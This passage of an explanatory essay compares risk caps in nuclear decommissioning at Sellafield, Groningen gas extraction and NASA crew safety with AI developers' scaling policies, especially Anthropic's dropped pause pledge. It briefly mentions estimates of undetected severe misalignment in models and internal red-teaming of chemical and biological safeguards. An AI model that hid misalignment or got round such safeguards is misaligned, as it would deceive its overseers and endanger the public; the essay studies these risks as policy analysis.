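|---|---|---|---|
| Magnox Swarf Storage Silo | 2036 | 2046 | 2059 |
| First Generation Magnox Storage Pond | 2034 | 2033 | 2045 |
| Pile Fuel Cladding Silo | 2023 | 2030 | 2036 |

The 2018 figures were the operator's best estimates, while the others are the latest dates it agreed with ONR, so the first and last columns make the fairest comparison. The deadline for the Magnox silo was 25 years away in 2011 and 35 years away in 2024. The deadline for the Pile Fuel Cladding Silo was 12 years away in both years.

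The operator nevertheless assessed work on the Magnox silo in September 2024 as in line with the agreed plan, which was true only because the plan had changed. A later report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the operator had missed most of its annual targets for retrieving waste (The Chemical Engineer, *Sellafield failing to address ‘intolerable risks’, damning parliamentary report warns*). At that time, the operator expected to finish emptying the silo between 2054 and 2059.

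The operator also lowered its annual targets, which it sets partly on the basis of the previous year's performance. For waste removed from two of the old ponds, National Audit Office figures imply targets of about 550 units in 2020–21, 225 in 2021–22 and 144 in 2022–23. The operator missed all three, and it set no target for the ponds in 2023–24. A manager could defend each reduction as realistic, but together they made a slowing programme look closer to schedule than it was.

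There were good reasons for some of the delay. The pandemic closed much of the site, and old equipment kept breaking down. But the operator had also agreed with the Treasury in 2021 to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031, and staff shortages were increasingly closing buildings. The operator did not put the capability of its workforce ahead of that promise until late 2023, so for two years a spending agreement competed with reducing a risk that was supposed to take priority over everything else.

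The conditions still did some good. By December 2023 the operator had begun removing waste from all four of its oldest ponds and silos. It had also repackaged 916 corroding containers of plutonium, and ONR had closed two of its three most serious concerns about plutonium storage. Without the duty to keep reducing risk, the operator might have treated the old buildings as permanent. But the Magnox silo was leaking about 2,100 litres of contaminated water a day, and the leak may continue until the late 2040s or early 2050s. The operator and its regulators consider the danger to workers and the public low at that rate.

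### Groningen and the security of gas supply

The Dutch government had a safer option available, though officials doubted this. Gas extraction from the Groningen field, the largest in Europe, caused earthquakes. The strongest, near the village of Huizinge in August 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6. In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator advised cutting production as far and as fast as realistically possible. The minister first commissioned more studies, and production rose from about 48 billion cubic metres in 2012 to about 54 billion in 2013.

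At the time, there was no numerical limit on the risk from these earthquakes. In 2015 an advisory committee proposed that no one's chance of dying in one should exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. It would have let people stay temporarily in existing houses with a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 a year, provided the houses were being strengthened.

The argument against cutting production quickly was security of supply. Most Dutch homes burned Groningen gas, and their boilers couldn't safely use ordinary imported gas, which has a higher energy content. But suppliers can make imported gas suitable by adding nitrogen, and large users can switch fuels. The minimum that Groningen had to produce therefore depended partly on how much the government invested in alternatives.

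After another damaging earthquake in January 2018, the regulator advised limiting extraction to 12 billion cubic metres a year, and the government decided to end extraction by 2030. It stopped regular extraction in October 2023 and closed the field permanently by law in 2024. Ending extraction didn't bring every house within the safety limit, because earthquakes can continue for years afterwards and many houses still needed strengthening.

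The Dutch state decided how much gas the country needed while receiving most of the revenue from the field. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2023 that the authorities and companies involved had systematically ignored the interests of Groningen's residents. This doesn't prove that officials invented the supply problem, since people would have gone cold if gas had stopped overnight. But a government that profits from AI development has a similar conflict of interest, so it should not be the only judge of whether a pause is feasible.

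### NASA's limit on losing a crew

NASA had an option that met its safety limit when it first flew astronauts on SpaceX's Crew Dragon in 2020. The limit for private spacecraft carrying astronauts to the International Space Station was a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission of about 210 days, and NASA estimated Crew Dragon's risk at 1 in 276 before the flight. NASA could also have waited and kept buying seats on Russia's Soyuz.

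The case shows how much can depend on the risk calculation, but it can't show how to act when a limit can't be met. The two figures differ by less than 0.01 percentage points, and much of the estimated risk comes from tiny meteoroids and orbital debris, whose effects are hard to model. The US Government Accountability Office had warned in 2018 that NASA had no consistent approach to assessing the risk of losing a crew.

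If an estimate comes out at 1 in 260, just over the limit, engineers have a strong reason to look for cautious assumptions they can relax, but if it comes out at 1 in 280, just under it, they have much less reason to look for optimistic ones. Repeated often enough, this moves estimates to the permitted side of the limit even though every correction is honest. The remedy is to agree on the method first and to check favorable estimates as thoroughly as unfavorable ones.

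The HSE document *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets a similar standard for British industry. It treats relaxing a safety measure as exceptional, justified, for example, by new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought.

### Keeping an exception temporary

Sellafield shows that a deadline alone is weak protection. Suppose the government accepts a policy with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe each year and promises to end it after five years, for a total risk of about 2.5%. Two five-year extensions would raise the total to about 7.2%, but officials who consider each extension separately see only another 2.5%, which they have accepted before.

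The government could set a limit on the exception's total risk as well as an end date. Once the total reached 2.5%, ministers would have to make a new decision, taking the whole amount into account. A determined government could still extend the exception, but people would at least see how much risk the extensions had added.

When an operator argues against an expensive improvement largely because its ageing plant will close soon, ONR accepts the argument only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed. If the risk is in the unacceptable region, ONR normally rejects the argument outright. By this standard, AI companies that promise to develop dangerous systems only until safety research catches up couldn't use that promise as a reason to skip precautions.

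ONR also expects operators' reviews to cover at least the next ten years of a plant's operation, including how long it would take to build a replacement if nothing else could do the plant's job. Likewise, if the government's only way to get back to 1% is a verified agreement with a rival country, it should start developing ways to verify such an agreement well before the date it has promised.

ONR records different kinds of reasons separately. It first judges whether an operator has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable, without considering wider matters such as government policy or the effects on other sites. Those matters can still influence what ONR does next, but they can't make an inadequate safety case adequate. Similarly, a government that continues AI development out of fear of a rival should record that as its reason, without changing its risk estimate.

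People with a stake in the result shouldn't measure progress. The National Audit Office reports that in 2023 Sellafield's operator paid £2.1 million more in staff bonuses than it should have, without resolving concerns raised by the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority and by members of the operator's own board. The sum is small beside the site's annual spending of £2.7 billion, but the overpayment is a reason to have an outside body decide whether the conditions have been met.

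### Where the comparison with a global catastrophe fails

The British limits are stricter than the government's cap. If every catastrophe killed everyone, the cap would allow each person an annual risk of about 1 in 3,000, more than three times HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public. At 6%, the risk would be about 20 times that limit. The comparison is rough, because HSE's figure applies to a single activity while the government's cap covers all causes. Still, a government shouldn't cite nuclear regulation as a precedent for tolerating a 6% risk.

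Conditions also protect people less when the disaster is global and permanent. After a serious local accident, regulators can learn from what happened, and they can evacuate the district or compensate its residents. A family in Groningen that learned how dangerous its house was could in principle move away, but people told about a risk of human extinction can only argue about it. If the catastrophe happens during the exception, nobody will be able to review the exception or bring the risk back under the limit.

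Progress is also harder to measure in AI safety than at Sellafield. Sellafield's operator can count the boxes of waste it removes from the silo, and each one reduces what is left. AI safety research has no equivalent count, and new AI systems may add danger faster than the research removes it.

Enforcement also differs. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can prosecute an operator. Sellafield's operator was fined £332,500 after ONR prosecuted it for breaking cyber security rules. No comparable authority has power over a national government that decides to race to develop AI, so enforcing conditions on that government depends on its own courts and voters, or on any treaties it has signed.

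Finally, Britain makes most of its allowances for dangers that already exist. ONR expects a new nuclear facility to be within the upper limits from the start, but allows more for old buildings because nobody can undo the decision to fill them with waste. Existing AI systems and the danger of war resemble the Sellafield silo, since a government has to manage them whatever it decides. A more powerful system that nobody has built yet is more like a new reactor. The reasoning that lets Sellafield operate above its limits might justify accepting the 6% risk that remains under a pause, but not the 9 percentage points that racing would add.

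## What AI developers' policies say when pausing alone may not lower the risk

A government can order every AI developer in its territory to pause, but a company can pause only its own work. If its rivals continue with weaker safeguards, its pause might do little to lower total risk and could even raise it. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave this reason for dropping a pledge to pause.

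### From a pledge to a plan

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy matched levels of capability with required safeguards, and Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

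The pledge always had an exception based on what competitors did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, traces how that exception widened. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

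Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removes the pledge and separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could automate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including teams backed by leading states, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models for dangerous tendencies, and publish the findings with outside review. It says it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

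The stated reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

### How far this resembles an unreachable cap

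Neither version sets a numerical cap on the probability of catastrophe, and Anthropic still states its risk estimates in words. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August under the new policy, claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't detected is "very unlikely" in its models. Readers can't check an estimate in that form against a numerical limit such as 1%.

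Like a cap, the old policy ruled out models with unacceptable risk whatever their benefits. But Anthropic could always comply by pausing, because the policy covered only its own models. The government's 1% cap covers total risk, which exceeds 1% even under a pause. Anthropic's difficulty was that pausing, the one option sure to comply with its policy, might make the world more dangerous.

### What a solo pause does to total risk

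An example with invented numbers shows when Anthropic's argument holds. Suppose total risk is 10%, as under the status quo in the running example, and one company's pause would remove 2 percentage points if nothing else changed. Its rivals then gain customers, staff and influence over the pace of development, which adds some risk back. Total risk falls to 9.5% if they add 1.5 points, but rises to 11% if they add 3. The pause lowers total risk only if rivals add back less than 2 points.

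The company may not know which case it is in. If it thinks there is a one in three chance that rivals will add 3 points and a two in three chance that they will add 1.5, it expects them to add 2 points on average, and pausing makes no difference to the expected total. Continuing gives a lower expected total only if the chance of 3 points is above one in three.

Suppose a company tolerates a 1% risk of catastrophe, and continuing at its present pace carries a 10% risk. If pausing alone would lower the risk to 9.5%, it could be the least risky choice even though it exceeds the cap by 8.5 points. If pausing would instead raise the risk to 11%, the company would have a reason to continue at its present pace, but that wouldn't by itself justify speeding up, which needs a separate estimate. If racing added 1 point through the company's own models and another by making its rivals hurry, the total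 risk would be 12%, higher than from pausing or continuing.

The company could also pause briefly. A delay shorter than its lead gives rivals little chance to overtake it. If a six-week delay removed 0.3 percentage points of risk and rivals added back 0.1, total risk would be 9.8%, slightly lower than the 10% from continuing. A long pause would be much worse if rivals responded by adding 3 points.

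#### Two companies waiting for each other

Suppose two identical companies each contribute 2 percentage points of risk. If both pause, total risk falls by 4 points to 6%, the same level as after the pause in the running example.

| What the companies do | Total risk if a lone rival adds back 1.5 points | Total risk if a lone rival adds back 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10% | 10% |
| One pauses | 9.5% | 11% |
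| Both pause | 6% | 6% |

If a rival left developing alone would add back 1.5 points of risk, a company that cares only about total risk should pause whatever the other does. But each company could also say that its marginal risk is only half a point, because pausing alone would remove only that much. Both would then pass a 1-point cap on marginal risk and keep developing, although they could remove 4 points by pausing together.

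If a lone rival would add back 3 points, each company should pause only if it expects the other to do the same. Two companies that would both rather stop could continue indefinitely because neither trusts the other to stop too. Reliable information about each other's plans might be enough to let both pause. If they also want each other's customers, each may prefer to let the other pause alone, so they would probably need an enforceable agreement or a law.

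### When Anthropic would still delay

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it makes a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make this argument. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

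A company with a clear lead can pause for a while without letting a less careful rival overtake it, and being overtaken is less dangerous if all its rivals are careful. Both commitments therefore cover cases where a pause is unlikely to backfire, but neither covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, which may well be the usual case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report from November 2026.

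Uncertainty about competitors also now favours continuing development. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. A company that can't see inside its rivals' laboratories will often lack the evidence it needs to move from either starting point.

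Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This sentence, first added in April, makes clear that Anthropic may pause in a close race but doesn't have to.

The revisions also changed which models count as highly capable. In version 3.0, a model had to be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Version 3.4 has two conditions, either of which is enough. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

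The doubling test may matter soon. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Its researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The policy's test instead concerns overall capabilities and compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly to research.

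### Who decides, and by what rule

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors, must also approve the Risk Report. The board can change the policy but must consult the trust first.

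If Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low, its policy requires it to say so. It must also report how its safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These are useful conditions for operating above a safety limit, but the policy sets no deadline for reducing the risk and no ceiling on how much may build up in the meantime.

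Anthropic's rule depends on its competitive position. If it has a clear lead, it may not proceed without a strong argument for safety, which works much like the government's original cap. In a close race, it has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This second requirement resembles an expected-value rule with an unstated penalty on risk, and the public can't check how heavily Anthropic weighs a catastrophe.

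That doesn't quite match the reason Anthropic gave for the change. It argued that a solo pause could make the world less safe, which is a reason to choose whichever option has the lowest total risk. A developer following that rule would compare total risk with and without a pause each time, and pause whenever doing so lowered the risk. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to discuss its competitors and the benefits of continuing, but not to estimate what would happen if it paused. Anthropic could therefore justify going ahead in a Risk Report even if a pause would cut total risk from 10% to 9.5%.

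Other developers' frameworks also take competitors into account. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This clause and Google DeepMind's allowance for comparisons with competitors are both closer to a cap on marginal risk than to a rule for minimising total risk.

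Anthropic takes a firmer position, saying it will maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its competitors do. A careless rival could therefore stop Anthropic from adding stronger safeguards but wouldn't give it a reason to remove these protections.

### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, thinks the company should never have seemed to promise a unilateral pause. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would pass the next danger thresholds within about two years. People understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed hackers once that happened. Karnofsky saw no way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work about as severely.

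He also thinks the pledge distorted Anthropic's judgement of risk. If declaring that a model had passed a threshold could force the company to stop, staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Any cap has this drawback if the people it restrains also measure the risk.

Karnofsky prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and there is some evidence that they work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders its bug bounty programme rewards for doing so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, nearly three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal partly because it expected to succeed, and it judged the result itself. A company can also meet every such goal while total risk rises.

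These points show that the old pledge would have been expensive and hard to apply, but not that a solo pause would raise total risk. Karnofsky bases that claim on his judgement of how others would react. He expects a pause in the current political climate to make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals attract money and staff. He also thinks the leader in a race is more credible when proposing a draw than a company that has already dropped out.

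Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. Karnofsky discounts this possible benefit. In the example where rivals add back 3 points, the pause would still lower total risk if the signal led to measures that removed more than 1 point. Nobody has measured how much risk rivals would add back or how much the signal would remove.

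Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could become the right choice. He objects to committing to one beforehand because he doubts that anyone can specify the right conditions. This is a fair reason not to commit to an automatic trigger, but Anthropic could still commit to a procedure, such as having an outside body estimate the effect of a pause whenever the company calls industry-wide risk high.

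### What the critics object to

Williams and Freund viewed the change rather negatively at first but became more positive. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than maintain a promise it won't follow. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also welcome the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

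Their remaining objections are mostly that little still binds Anthropic. The company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They suggest commitments that would burden the company little and wouldn't depend on competitors, such as minimum spending on the safety goals and board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also argue that if, as Anthropic reasons, no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

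Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is mainly about trust. He argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, including in major life decisions. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, who says its employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Both men still accept that the old policy was unworkable for a company with Anthropic's aims. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to announce the change early than to break the pledge quietly later, but that the company should still face consequences for having made the pledge.

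His complaint matters for total risk as well as for honesty. When each company will pause only if it expects the other to, the 6% outcome depends on each believing the other. A company that withdraws a pledge once it becomes hard to keep gives its rivals less reason to believe the next one. In a second post under the same title, Mowshowitz calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". If competitors read it that way too, Anthropic's conditional promises will do little to persuade them to slow down.

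Mowshowitz also objects that the old exception applied only when someone else was about to pass a threshold without proper safeguards, whereas Anthropic is now willing to pass one first. This objection slightly overstates the change, since Anthropic must still delay if it is clearly ahead. But he is right about a close race, where Anthropic could pass a threshold a few weeks before anyone else and have no duty to stop.

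### Delays and calls for a slowdown in 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if safety progress was unsatisfactory. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* adds that it was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security projects.

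The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a binding pledge, but it is a weak test of the argument about solo pauses. Six weeks is shorter than the few months that Amodei says can separate US companies, so rivals may have had little time to take advantage. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Amodei described the company's launch setbacks as costly, yet Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but the episode gives little evidence of what Anthropic would do if a delay clearly hurt it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that AI safety advocates were increasingly criticizing the company at the time.

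Amodei announced the delay in a follow-up to his September essay, in which he had called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. He still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He wants a slower pace for everyone, which in the running example would lie between the status quo and the pause.

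By the end of November, none of this had given companies a dependable way to pause together. Anthropic and several other leading companies had signed an agreement with President Trump to police their own AI models, but if each company polices itself, none can count on the others to stop. Amodei's appeals made it easier for a competitor to slow down without looking foolish, but the competitor still had no way to check what Anthropic or anyone else was doing.

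His proposed laws would come much closer. They would stop companies from training or deploying models past certain capability thresholds unless safety improved correspondingly, and would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. They would also place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". These evaluators could supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's policy requires before Anthropic must match their safeguards. Companies waiting for one another could then slow down together, and regulators would decide when a model was safe enough.

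A US law wouldn't bind developers in China, whose models Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, and Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days. One wait of 60 to 90 days is well within the US lead. Three in a row could use up 6 to 9 months of it if developing each model required the previous one, though researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. A slowdown longer than the lead would need an agreement with China that each side could verify.
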